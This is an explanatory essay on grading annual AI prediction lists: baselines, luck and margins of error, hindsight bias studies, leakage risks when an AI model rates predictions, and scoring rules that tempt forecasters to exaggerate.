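People who publish annual AI predictions write their own questions and rarely give probabilities for anyone else's. Comparing them is like comparing Ana and Chloe after removing Ben from the table. Ana's and Chloe's four scores are then consistent with any difference in skill, because the grader can always explain the scores by assuming that Chloe's questions were harder or easier. No statistical method can determine the difference in skill from those scores alone.

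Prediction lists that answer different questions can be compared only through a baseline, which serves as a forecaster who answered every question. The grader compares authors by how much better they did than the baseline. Authors will still do best by choosing subjects they know better than outsiders do, but that is the knowledge readers want from a prediction list.

The comparison is fair only if the baseline is equally good on every list. Suppose the baseline is an AI system that forecasts benchmark results well but assigns a 50% chance to lawsuits that informed outsiders correctly put at 10%. An author who writes about lawsuits would gain about half a bit per prediction on average just by repeating the outsiders' 10%. Authors who write about benchmarks would have no such advantage. A grader can look for this problem by checking the baseline's calibration separately for each subject.

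Forecasters could also create overlap by answering each other's questions. If ten forecasters each wrote ten predictions, and all ten gave probabilities for the full set of 100, a grader could compare their average scores directly, and nobody could improve their score by avoiding difficult questions.

### Worlds that can be run again

A real event either happens or doesn't, so a single outcome is little help in judging whether 60% or 70% was the better forecast. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing AI models on simulated worlds. The researchers run a simulation to a certain point, give the models a written report on its state and history, and ask them to forecast what will happen next. They then rerun the simulation from that point, usually 1,000 times with different random numbers, and treat the share of runs in which an event occurs as its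 true probability.

If the true probability is q and the forecast is f, the score is (f − q)², which is the expected Brier score minus the part that no forecaster can avoid. A forecast of 70% for an event with a true chance of 60% scores 0.01. On a real question, the same forecast would get a Brier score of 0.09 if the event happened and 0.49 if it didn't. With 1,000 runs, the estimate of q is usually within about three percentage points of the exact value.

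This is especially useful for rare events, since a grader would otherwise need a very large number of questions to tell a 1% forecast from a 5% one. Lee and colleagues tested 24 models on 940 rare events, such as disasters, in a version of the city-building game SimCity. The events had an average true probability of 1.5%, but each model's average forecast was between 5% and 30%. None of the models did better than always forecasting 5%, although that rule benefited from the knowledge that no event in the set had a probability above 5%.

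In FreeCiv, a strategy game about competing civilizations, the models also failed to beat a simple base rate on questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%. The base rate came from how often similar events occurred in other games, which the models did not see. The researchers asked for the lowest reasoning setting wherever they could control it, so the results probably understate what the models can do.

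Models' results in the simulations correlated strongly (0.86) with their general capabilities. But skill at forecasting a game may not carry over to AI laws or company deals, and nobody can rerun 2026 to find the true probability of a prediction on an annual list.

### How much luck remains

Even after a fair adjustment for difficulty, luck can decide the ranking on a short list. For n independent predictions that each have probability h of coming true, the hit rate has a 95% margin of about

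1.96 × √(h(1 − h)/n).

With h = 50%, the margin is 31 percentage points for ten predictions and 12 points for 69. The State of AI Report's 48% hit rate therefore has a range of roughly 36% to 60%, before considering the doubtful verdicts. Its drop from five hits to two on the 2025 list is 30 points, just within the margin for a single list. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 384 predictions, or 38 years of lists at ten a year.

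Probabilities help, but not enough to rank similar forecasters on a short list of questions. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) shows that if two people answer the same N independent questions and their forecasts typically differ by δ, the standard deviation of the difference between their average Brier scores is less than δ/√N. With 100 questions and forecasts that typically differ by ten percentage points, this limit is 0.01, so the gap should be more than 0.02 before a grader concludes that one forecaster is better. In two prediction tournaments discussed in the paper, the gap between first and third place was less than 0.01.

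Luck can affect a comparison even with a larger set of questions. On 200 market questions, Murphy's AI system led Cassi AI's by 1.7 points on the Brier Index, too little to rule out chance. Murphy had removed much of the noise due to difficulty by comparing the systems on the same questions, which isn't possible with two annual lists of different questions.

A grader can detect skill from far fewer bold forecasts than cautious ones. Suppose a forecaster's probabilities are correct and the grader wants the expected total gain over the baseline to be twice its standard deviation. This takes roughly eight independent predictions if the forecaster says 60% and the baseline is 5%, but about 1,600 if the forecaster says 55% and the baseline is 50%. A list of ten can provide useful evidence about someone who often disagrees strongly with outsiders, but almost none about someone who differs from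 them only slightly.

These calculations assume independent outcomes, but predictions about AI often depend on the same developments. A sudden loss of investor confidence, for example, could make predictions about a company's revenue, a stock market listing and a new data center all fail in the same month. If every pair of predictions on a list of n has correlation r, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + (n − 1)r). For ten predictions and a correlation of 0.2, it rises from 31 to 52 points, about the same as for three or four independent predictions. For the State of AI Report's 69 predictions, a correlation of 0.2 within each year's list, and none between years, would widen the margin from 12 to about 19 points.

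Metaculus gives less weight to questions that are highly correlated with others in the same tournament. For annual lists, a grader can estimate a score's uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole years at random from the record and recalculating the score. But even the State of AI Report has only eight graded years, so the estimate would be rough.

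## Judging difficulty after the outcome is known

Most annual lists are published without a baseline, so the grader has to estimate one later, already knowing what happened. Hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was more predictable than it was, distorts this estimate in both directions. A prediction that came true looks obvious, so the forecaster gets too little credit for boldness, while one that failed looks foolish because the event now seems less likely than it did at the time. When Benaich and his co-authors graded their o1 prediction in October 2025, DeepSeek-R1 had been out for almost nine months, so it was easy to explain why an open-source model had caught up, though a year earlier people would have had to guess whether one would.

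### The founding experiments

Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, describes three experiments with university students in Israel. In the first, students read short accounts of little-known events, including a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkas of Nepal. They then gave a probability for each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence stating which outcome had occurred, but each group was given a different outcome, so three of the four were false.

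Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. A Gurka victory, which did not happen, got 21% from students who read no ending and 38% from those who read that the Gurkas had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events and several groups of students. In all 24, students who were told an outcome gave it a higher probability than those who were not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

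The students also differed in how relevant they found the evidence. One sentence described British officers as having "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkas had won.

Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helped. In Fischhoff's second experiment, students who were told the outcome and asked to answer as if they did not know it still rated it 9.2 points higher than students who really did not know. The third experiment, which is the closest to estimating a baseline, asked students to guess the answers of other students who had not known the outcome. Students who knew the outcome themselves guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not.

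People also misremember their own forecasts. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked students to give probabilities for 15 possible results of President Nixon's 1972 trip to China, such as a meeting with Mao, and 15 of his trip to the Soviet Union. Between two weeks and several months after each trip, they unexpectedly asked the students to recall their answers. For events they thought had happened, about three-quarters of the students tended to remember higher probabilities than they had given. The effect was weaker for events they thought had not happened, where 57% tended to remember lower probabilities than they had given.

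For events that students thought had happened, the share showing the bias was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. The difference is only borderline statistically significant, but it suggests that the bias may be a greater problem when people grade their own lists after a year. The false memories also hid the students' mistakes. By the students' own account, 16% of the events they had originally given a 5% chance had occurred, but hardly any of the events they remembered giving less than a 30% chance had.

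### What hindsight does to a score

On average, reading an outcome roughly doubled the odds that Fischhoff's students gave it. Suppose a grader's baseline estimate shifts by the same factor, so that the odds double if the event happened and halve if it did not. The two forecasts used earlier, 60% against a baseline of 5% and 98% against a baseline of 95%, would then score as follows.

| Forecast and result | Baseline at the time | Baseline in hindsight | Correct gain | Gain in hindsight |
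|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, hit | 5% | 9.5% | +3.58 bits | +2.66 bits |
| 60%, miss | 5% | 2.6% | −1.25 bits | −1.28 bits |
| 98%, hit | 95% | 97.4% | +0.045 bits | +0.008 bits |
| 98%, miss | 95% | 90.5% | −1.32 bits | −2.25 bits |

The successful long shot loses 0.93 bits, about 25 times as much as the successful near-certainty. A list of bold hits therefore loses far more to hindsight than a list of safe ones. The failed long shot barely changes, because its 5% baseline can fall only slightly. Halving the odds probably also exaggerates the effect on failed predictions, since the Nixon study's result was weaker for non-events.

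If two forecasters answered the same question, hindsight doesn't change their ranking, because the grader subtracts the same distorted baseline from both scores. Hindsight can change the ranking of annual lists because they cover different questions.

Learning the outcome may justify some increase in the estimated probability. Fischhoff and Beyth describe an urn with unknown numbers of red and blue balls. After two draws of each color, the chance of blue on the fifth draw is 50%. If the fifth ball is blue, the urn probably holds more blue balls than red, so the chance of blue was probably higher than it seemed. But the baseline should exclude even justified lessons from the outcome, because it is the probability an informed outsider would have given before the draw, which remains 50%.

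### How large and how reliable the effect is

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 results from 95 studies. Knowing the outcome moved judgments by an average of 0.39 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). If judgments follow a bell curve, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who do not.

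*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), an earlier analysis of 122 studies, called the overall effect small, with a correlation of 0.17. That equals about 0.35 standard deviations if the compared groups are the same size, so the two analyses nearly agree. Both found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, so the average may overstate the bias for real events.

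Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication from 2021, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failed ones from 2024 and 2025. The bias is well established across the literature, but a grader cannot assume it will appear at full strength in every set of ratings.

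An effect of 0.39 standard deviations is smaller than the ordinary disagreement between raters, so it may be hard to notice in any one person's estimates. Averaging many raters' estimates removes most of the disagreement, but not a bias they share.

### Why a known outcome looks inevitable

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) distinguishes three forms of the bias. People may misremember their forecast ("I said it would happen"), think the event was inevitable ("It had to happen"), or think they could have foreseen it ("I knew it would happen"). Roese and Vohs attribute the sense of inevitability mainly to how people make sense of events. Once people know an outcome, they more easily recall facts that fit it and connect those facts into a story. A better story produces a stronger bias. Even a surprising outcome can increase the bias if people find a satisfying explanation for it.

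Within weeks of a new AI model's release, its developers and outside commentators have usually explained the methods behind its results. A grader who has read these explanations has to judge how likely the results looked to someone who had not read them.

Self-esteem also affects self-graders differently from other people. According to Roese and Vohs, people who felt in control of something that went wrong tend to say they could never have seen it coming, while bystanders say they knew it would happen. By this account, forecasters would overestimate how reasonable their failed predictions had looked, and rivals would underestimate it.

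The three forms of hindsight bias do not always occur together. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' memories of their expectations shifted towards the outcome, yet they rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning it than before. A grader should therefore ask raters how probable the outcome was at a stated date, because asking "Was this foreseeable?" may measure something other than probability.

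### The patent experiments

Patent law provides the closest test of how people judge technical difficulty. An inventor can get a US patent only if the invention would not have been obvious at the time to someone with ordinary skill in the field. Judges and juries have to decide this years later, when they already know about the invention.

The law professor Gregory Mandel gave mock jurors scenarios based on real patent disputes. The scenarios described the earlier technology, other background and the problem the inventor was trying to solve. One group read only this material, while the other also read one sentence revealing the invention. Mandel summarizes the results in *A Nonobvious Comparison*.

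| Invention | Judged obvious without knowing the invention | Judged obvious knowing the invention |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball teaching aid | 34% | 71% |
| Fishing lure | 23% | 54% |

Most jurors who did not know the invention thought a solution would not have been obvious, while most who knew it thought one would have been. If the jurors' opinions followed a bell curve, the extra sentence shifted them by 0.97 standard deviations for the baseball product and 0.84 for the lure. Both shifts are more than twice the average in the 2004 meta-analysis.

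*Patently Non-Obvious* (Mandel, 2006) reports that warning jurors about hindsight bias did not reduce its effect, and neither did two legal tests that courts had developed to constrain judgments of obviousness. *Patently Non-Obvious II* proposes splitting the decision so that people judge obviousness before they learn what the invention is. Mandel called this the only known way to eliminate the effect.

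The gap would probably be smaller for AI predictions. Mandel's comparison group never saw the invention, so jurors who read the extra sentence learned both the solution and that somebody had found it. A grader who reads a prediction that an open-source model will beat o1 already knows what the event is, and learns from the outcome only that it happened. The patent results apply best when the grader has also learned how a laboratory achieved the result.

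### Judging a forecaster by the result

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker could have known. It differs from hindsight bias, which changes the grader's estimate of how likely the outcome was. A grader who has the correct baseline on record can still call a forecaster brilliant for a lucky hit or reckless for an unlucky miss.

Both biases may operate in many real judgments. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked some people whether a city should take precautions to protect a riverside property from flooding, and others whether it should have taken them before a flood that had already happened. *When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) reports that only 24% of those deciding in advance wanted the city to hire bridge tenders for the winter, while 56.9% of those judging afterwards said it should have done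 so. People who knew about the flood also gave it a higher probability, which is hindsight bias. Judging the city even more harshly because property was damaged would be outcome bias. Instructions meant to correct the jurors' judgments did not help here either.

A bad outcome can, however, be evidence of a bad decision, as *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, argues. Bayes' rule shows how strong that evidence is. Suppose a forecaster gave an event 40%, outsiders gave it 10%, and the grader starts out thinking that the two probabilities are equally likely to be correct. If the event happens, the chance that the forecaster was right rises from 50% to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 80%. If it doesn't, the chance falls only to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.9) = 40%. One miss is therefore weak evidence against a forecaster who never said that the event would probably happen.

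The gain over baseline also uses results in a measured way, giving this forecaster +2 bits for a hit and −0.58 for a miss. Luck affects the average less as questions accumulate. A grader who sees the results and then adds a separate mark for good judgment counts the results twice.

### Safeguards

Recording the forecaster's probability and the baseline when the prediction is made means that nobody has to reconstruct them after the outcome is known. In 2022, for example, forecasters recorded low probabilities that AI would soon win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so nobody can now plausibly claim that everyone expected it.

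Making a forecast without recording it does little to prevent hindsight bias. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked students who had made no forecasts about Nixon's trips what they would have predicted. Their answers showed much the same bias as those of students trying to remember forecasts they had made. More recently, *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* tested 399 people's memories of how confident they had been before a task. These memories shifted towards their actual performance by 0.36 standard deviations, and training in judging their own abilities made no significant difference.

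If no record exists, the best human raters are people who do not know the outcome. It does not seem to matter that the event is already over. Fischhoff cites five further experiments in which people gave an event the same probability whether its possible outcomes lay in the past or the future. Suitable raters are hard to find because almost anyone who understands AI well enough to judge the o1 prediction has heard of DeepSeek. Blind rating is more practical for obscure predictions, such as the one about JAX's share of code repositories.

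Raters who know the outcome can partly correct for hindsight bias. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, had participants judge the same scenarios several times. Participants gave lower probabilities when they were told to judge in foresight after being told to judge in hindsight. But a lower estimate can still be too high, as it was when Fischhoff asked his students to ignore the outcome.

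A grader can also mix predictions that came true with others that failed, so that raters can't guess the result from a prediction's presence on the list, as they easily could if it contained only famous successes. Mixing does not stop raters from being influenced by outcomes they know, or think they know. Fischhoff's false endings shifted students' probabilities too, so a mistaken belief about what happened can bias ratings in the same way as a correct one. After collecting the ratings, the grader should ask raters what they think happened to each prediction, and give more weight to ratings from people who had no idea. The Nixon study also asked about the results last, to avoid drawing attention to them.

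If some predictions in a mixed list have market prices from the time, the grader can also compare those prices with the raters' probabilities. Probabilities that are higher than the prices for hits and lower for misses reveal hindsight bias, and the grader can use the size of the gap to roughly correct the probabilities for predictions without a price.

Raters can also give reasons why the opposite might have happened. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which physicians read a patient's symptoms, considered several diagnoses, and learned which was correct. Those who had to give a reason for each possible diagnosis still showed hindsight bias, but less than those who did not. For the o1 prediction, a rater might write that OpenAI's training method could have been hard to copy, or that US export controls could have left Chinese labs short of chips.

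Two or three reasons why the outcome could have been different are enough. In several studies, people who had to give ten such reasons found this difficult, apparently concluded that the alternative had been implausible, and showed more hindsight bias.

Roese and Vohs call the strategy of asking for opposing reasons consistently effective, but the evidence for attempts to reduce hindsight bias in general is less encouraging. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that included such attempts, though these studies used a range of methods and the average could hide one that works. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a review of the work that followed the 1975 paper, concludes that warnings have no discernible effect and that helping people reconstruct their past perspective "might help". Asking for opposing reasons takes little effort, but it does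 not replace a recorded probability.

Expertise does not reliably protect against the bias either. The 1991 meta-analysis linked expertise to less bias, but the 2004 one, which defined expertise more strictly, found no relationship.

### An AI system as the rater

An AI model trained before the outcome could, in principle, rate a prediction's difficulty without knowing what happened. The grader would give the model only information from before the prediction appeared and ask for a probability. But if the model has later information, its estimate moves towards what happened, much as in hindsight bias. In the worst case, a model that has learned the outcome might give 95% to an event that outsiders had put at 5%. A forecaster who said 60% would then lose 0.66 bits for a correct prediction that should have earned 3.58.

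Training data is one source of leaks. Developers publish knowledge cutoff dates for their models, but Paleka and colleagues warn that these are not guarantees. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 gave its cutoff as October 2023 and initially reported no record of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly dated the meeting to November 15. They acknowledge that this could have been a guess, because in October journalists had discussed a possible visit. The background instructions that companies add to their chatbots may also mention recent events, even if the training data does not.

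The model's release date is a safer limit, because a fixed version cannot have been trained on anything later. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o could therefore rate the State of AI Report's October 2024 predictions without having seen the outcomes. But OpenAI announced o1 in September, so the grader would have to explain o1 to the model using documents from the time. An older model may also forecast less well than current ones, so avoiding leaks can mean accepting a less informed baseline.

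Searching for those documents can cause another leak. Search engines let users limit results by date, but publishers update pages without changing the date, and old articles may appear beside new headlines. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organization that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to the months before the announcement, but one result, supposedly from January, mentioned the prize.

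Even genuine old pages can reveal later events if a modern search engine selects them. A search for "jan 6" limited to dates before 2020 returned prominent results about US politics, although few people made that connection before the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. Filtering out pages that mention later events does not fix this, because the selection of the remaining pages can still reflect those events. It is safer to search a collection of documents saved before the prediction appeared, especially with a simple keyword search that uses no later data.

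The choice of questions can also reveal their answers. Suppose a researcher in early 2024 tests a model only on questions that have already resolved, and one of them asks whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036. The answer must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% in another were trivial for a similar reason. Other researchers write questions from news reports after the event, which favors things that happened. One such question, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand, was whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit.

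Annual lists are less vulnerable to this problem because their authors wrote the predictions in advance, and most of the predictions have a deadline of about a year. The grader should include every prediction whose deadline has passed and use the original wording. For example, the broader version of the State of AI Report's prediction about inference chips, "acquires or builds", could lead a model to infer that no acquisition took place.

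A model that copies human forecasts is less of a concern here than in a test of forecasting skill. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model may have had access to human forecasts of the same events, which makes it circular to claim that the model matches human forecasters. But a grader who wants to know what outsiders expected in October 2024 can still use the model's answer if it repeats a market price from that month.

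Telling a current model to ignore everything after a certain date is riskier. Fischhoff's students received much the same instruction, and it removed little of their bias. A grader trying this should first test the model on past predictions with recorded market prices, including some that came true and some that did not. If its estimates are systematically closer to the outcomes than the prices were, the model may be using later knowledge, or it may forecast better than the market. Running the same test on a model released before the outcomes helps separate these explanations, because that model can beat the prices only by forecasting well or by luck.

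## What rewarding boldness does to forecasters

A grader with a fair baseline may want to give forecasters more credit for correct predictions that outsiders thought unlikely. The grader has to choose the scoring rule carefully, because forecasters who know it will change their predictions to suit it.

### Paying only for hits

Under one tempting rule, a hit earns 1/b points, where b is the event's baseline probability, and a miss loses nothing. A hit on an event with a 50% baseline earns 2 points, and a hit on one with a 5% baseline earns 20.

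Under this rule, a forecaster who knows nothing beyond the baseline expects b × 1/b = 1 point from each prediction, however likely the event is. Their expected score equals the number of predictions they make, so whoever makes the most predictions wins on average. On the podcast Freakonomics, the economist Steven Levitt recalled that his mother predicted a stock market crash every year and had been right twice in fifteen years. With a base rate of 2/15, each correct prediction would score 7.5 points, so she would have scored 15 points from 15 predictions without knowing when a crash was coming.

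Limiting everybody to ten predictions removes the advantage of a long list, but long shots still have an advantage. Suppose a skilled forecaster finds ten events with a baseline of 10% and a true chance of 20%, and so expects 20 points. Twenty rivals who know nothing each pick ten events with a 1% chance, and expect 10 points each. Each hit earns them 100 points, and if the events are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the 200 comes true. The skilled forecaster can reach 100 points only if all ten predictions succeed, so one of the rivals will usually finish first.

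Deducting a point for every prediction would reduce the ignorant forecaster's expected total to zero, but a lucky long shot would still win the contest. The rule also awards the same score for a hit whether the forecaster put the event at 11% or 60%, whereas the gain over baseline depends on the stated probability. Under that score, someone who says 60% for events that have a 1% chance, and that outsiders also put at 1%, loses an average of 1.2 bits per prediction.

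### Why contests reward exaggeration

A proper scoring rule encourages forecasters who want the best expected score to report what they believe. Many forecasters would rather finish first, which can require a forecast that differs from their beliefs.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters, here called Nora and Omar, who compete for one prize. Nora believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and Omar believes it has a 90% chance. If both are honest, Nora gets the better score only if the event does not happen, which she considers 20% likely. If she says 95% instead, she wins when the event happens, which she considers 80% likely. Exaggerating worsens her expected Brier score only from 0.16 to 0.18 but quadruples her chance of winning.

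In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) analyzed forecasters who care partly about their own proper score and partly about beating a rival. These forecasters typically serve their goals best by reporting probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe. Lichtendahl and Winkler also show how a reader can adjust the reported probabilities to allow for this, if the reader has some idea of how competitive the forecasters are.

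An honest forecaster is even less likely to win against a large field of contestants. Imagine ten independent events that each have a 50% chance. An honest forecaster says 50% every time and gets a Brier score of 0.25, the best that anyone could expect. A gambler who picks 0% or 100% at random each time expects a score of 0.50, but has a 5.5% chance of guessing at least eight events correctly and beating the honest forecaster. With 100 such gamblers, the chance that at least one beats the honest forecaster is 99.6%.

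Some contestants plan for this openly. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 college basketball prediction contest on Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions. Landgraf modeled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Forecasting tournaments can create the same incentive when they reward only the leaders. The Good Judgment Project gave its top 2% the title of superforecaster and paid for their travel to a conference. Sempere and Lawsen add that contestants have a reason to keep information from one another, and suggest this may be why most forecasts on the public site Good Judgment Open come without explanation.

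### Standing out and staying close

Annual lists have no formal prize, but a forecaster whose bold prediction comes true may get publicity, clients or investors. Levitt observes that economists who foresaw the financial crisis constantly remind people of it, while hardly anybody benefits from publicizing another person's 118 false predictions. He adds that pension fund managers have the opposite incentive and often prefer to predict what everyone else predicts, because then nobody can blame them much for being wrong.

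*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models both incentives for forecasts of a number. Each forecaster combines a shared expectation with private evidence. If public information suggests the economy will grow by 2%, a forecaster's private evidence points to 4%, and the two are equally reliable, the honest forecast is 3%.

In a contest with very many forecasters, where the closest forecast wins, the best strategy is to give private evidence more weight than an honest forecast would. Moving slightly from the honest forecast of 3%, further away from the shared expectation of 2%, barely reduces the chance of being right. But it leaves fewer rivals likely to be right at the same time, because most of them stay closer to 2%. When all the contestants reason this way, the weight on private evidence in this example rises from 50% to 62%, and the forecast rises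 from 3% to 3.24%.

A forecaster who wants to look well informed has the opposite incentive, at least if the audience takes forecasts at face value. Forecasting 3% reveals private evidence of 4%, which the forecaster expects to turn out too high. The forecaster would look better informed by forecasting 2.5%, which implies private evidence of 3%. An audience that understands this will stop taking the number literally. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, forecasts then become less precise, and a forecaster may reveal only whether growth will be high or low. Vague predictions can therefore come from concern for reputation as well as from carelessness.

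These results assume that forecasters know no more than the audience about their own talent. Forecasters who know they are good have a reason to exaggerate, because well-informed people disagree with the shared expectation more often. Ottaviani and Sørensen also leave out people who gain when others act on their forecasts, such as leaders of AI companies trying to attract investors.

Some evidence supports both incentives. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies in which high forecasts tended to be too high and low ones too low, as the contest model predicts. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, describes a laboratory experiment on reputation in which people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain. This fits the reputation model, in which forecasters gain little by moving towards a shared expectation when that expectation is weak.

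### Paying with lottery tickets

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always give forecasters a strict incentive to be honest if it picks its winner without randomness. Such a contest has only finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can choose from infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest forecasts must do as well as the honest one.

Their remedy is a lottery. Each forecaster's score is 1 minus the Brier score, so that higher is better, and with n forecasters the chance of winning the prize is

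1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

Nora cannot influence Omar's score, so her best chance of winning is to maximize her own expected score, which means being honest. By her own beliefs, she has a 50.5% chance of winning if she says 80% and a 49.4% chance if she says 95%.

The drawback is that the best forecaster often loses. No one can have more than twice an equal share of the tickets, so in a contest with 100 people, even a perfect forecaster has at most a 2% chance of winning. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a second version that holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of events grows.

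The better forecaster's chance of winning grows slowly with the number of events, though. A forecaster whose expected score is 0.05 better than a rival's has about a 56% chance of winning over ten events, and needs roughly 1,100 events for a 95% chance. The lottery also requires a score with upper and lower limits, so it can't use the unlimited log score that the gain over baseline depends on.

For annual lists, it is simpler not to award a prize for first place. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that honesty is again the best strategy if the audience commits in advance to judging each forecaster by the size of the error. A grader can do something similar by announcing the scoring rule beforehand and publishing every forecaster's score with its margin of error.

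### People who called extreme events

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang studied forecasters who had spectacular successes. They used seven consecutive half-yearly surveys in which the Wall Street Journal asked roughly 50 economists to forecast figures such as inflation and interest rates. They counted a forecast as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average forecast.

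Economists who correctly predicted more extreme outcomes were less accurate overall, with a correlation of 0.53 between their success at extreme predictions and their average error. Denrell (2013), in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, reports that the analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst record of all, missing by an average of 41.5%, compared with 17.4% for the others. Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation after visiting a jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, but he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous surveys.

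Denrell and Fang argue that because extreme outcomes are rare, forecasters who consider all the evidence seldom predict them. Those who overreact to one striking piece of evidence predict them often and are occasionally right. Fang warns in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that awards for the forecaster of the year may go to "a procession of cranks".

A review on the investing blog Daily Speculations objects that the data cover only three years, from mid-2002 to mid-2005, and that the correlation is partly built into the measure. The second objection is important because someone who makes many extreme forecasts will get more of them right by chance and will also have a larger average error.

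A correct extreme prediction can help show whether a forecaster is careful or reckless. Suppose, for example, that 90% of forecasters are careful and 10% are reckless, and that an extreme event happens in one year out of ten. Careful forecasters predict it in 10% of the years when it happens and 1% of the years when it does not. Reckless forecasters predict it half the time, whatever the evidence.

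| What the grader knows about a forecaster | Chance that the forecaster is reckless |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| Predicted an extreme event, result unknown | 75% |
| Predicted one that happened | 36% |
| Predicted two that happened, false alarms not counted | 74% |

A forecaster who gets an extreme prediction right is more likely to be reckless than one the grader knows nothing about, as Denrell and Fang argue. But that forecaster is much less likely to be reckless than one the grader knows only to have made an extreme prediction. Successful bold predictions do signal competence if the grader also counts the false alarms, so Denrell goes too far when he says they do not signal it at all. In this example, 53% of the careful forecasters' extreme predictions come true, compared with 10% of the reckless forecasters'.

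### The forecaster's dilemma

People mostly discuss forecasts after something dramatic has happened, so false alarms are easy to ignore. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that grading forecasts only when the outcome is dramatic can rank a deliberately bad forecaster above the best possible one.

The researchers simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. One forecaster always knew the predictable part and forecast exactly that. An "extremist" had the same information but always added 2.5 to the forecast, two and a half times the typical spread of the outcomes.

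| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

Over all the outcomes, the extremist's average error was about four times that of the best possible forecasts, but on the highest 5% of outcomes it was smaller. Those outcomes averaged about 2.1, mostly because the unpredictable part happened to be high. The best possible forecasts for them averaged only about 0.7, because nobody could have foreseen the rest. The extremist's forecasts averaged about 3.2, which was slightly closer.

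Accurate forecasts will look bad if people check them only after a disaster. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) notes that forecasters can exaggerate the chance of a disaster without penalty if nobody checks their forecasts in quiet times. The same applies to predictions of unlikely AI events. If 100 events each have a 5% chance of happening, and outsiders also put each at 5%, a forecaster who says 60% for each can expect to gain 18 bits on the five that happen and lose 119 bits on the 95 that don't. An article about who predicted the year's biggest surprises would report only the 18-bit gain.

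The effect depends on how predictable the events are. When Lerch and colleagues made the predictable part of the outcomes large enough, the best possible forecaster scored best even on the extreme outcomes. Lists of surprising AI events are unlikely to meet this condition, because most informed people did not predict those events.

A grader can still focus on bold predictions by selecting them by forecast rather than outcome. Grading every prediction that differed from the baseline by at least 30 percentage points is fair, because it includes the failures. *The Calls We Got Right*, the State of AI Report's page about its best predictions, selects by outcome, so it is best read alongside the full scorecard.

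For forecasts of a quantity, Lerch and colleagues recommend scores that give more weight to the thresholds that matter, such as very high inflation, but still count every forecast. On one such score, which used only thresholds in the top 5%, the best possible forecaster got 0.018 and the extremist got 0.575, where lower is better.

### When bold forecasts are better

Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that stock analysts' bold forecasts of company earnings were more accurate on average than their herding forecasts. They called a forecast bold if it was above both the consensus and the analyst's own previous forecast, or below both, and herding otherwise. Bold forecasts were more common among analysts who were experienced, worked for large brokerages, had been accurate before, and followed fewer industries.

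This does not contradict Denrell and Fang, who looked at departures of more than 20% from the consensus, while Clement and Tse's definition of boldness includes small ones. An analyst who follows a few companies closely may also know something that others do not, which is harder for someone forecasting national inflation. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, an honest forecaster should move further from the consensus when their private evidence is more reliable.

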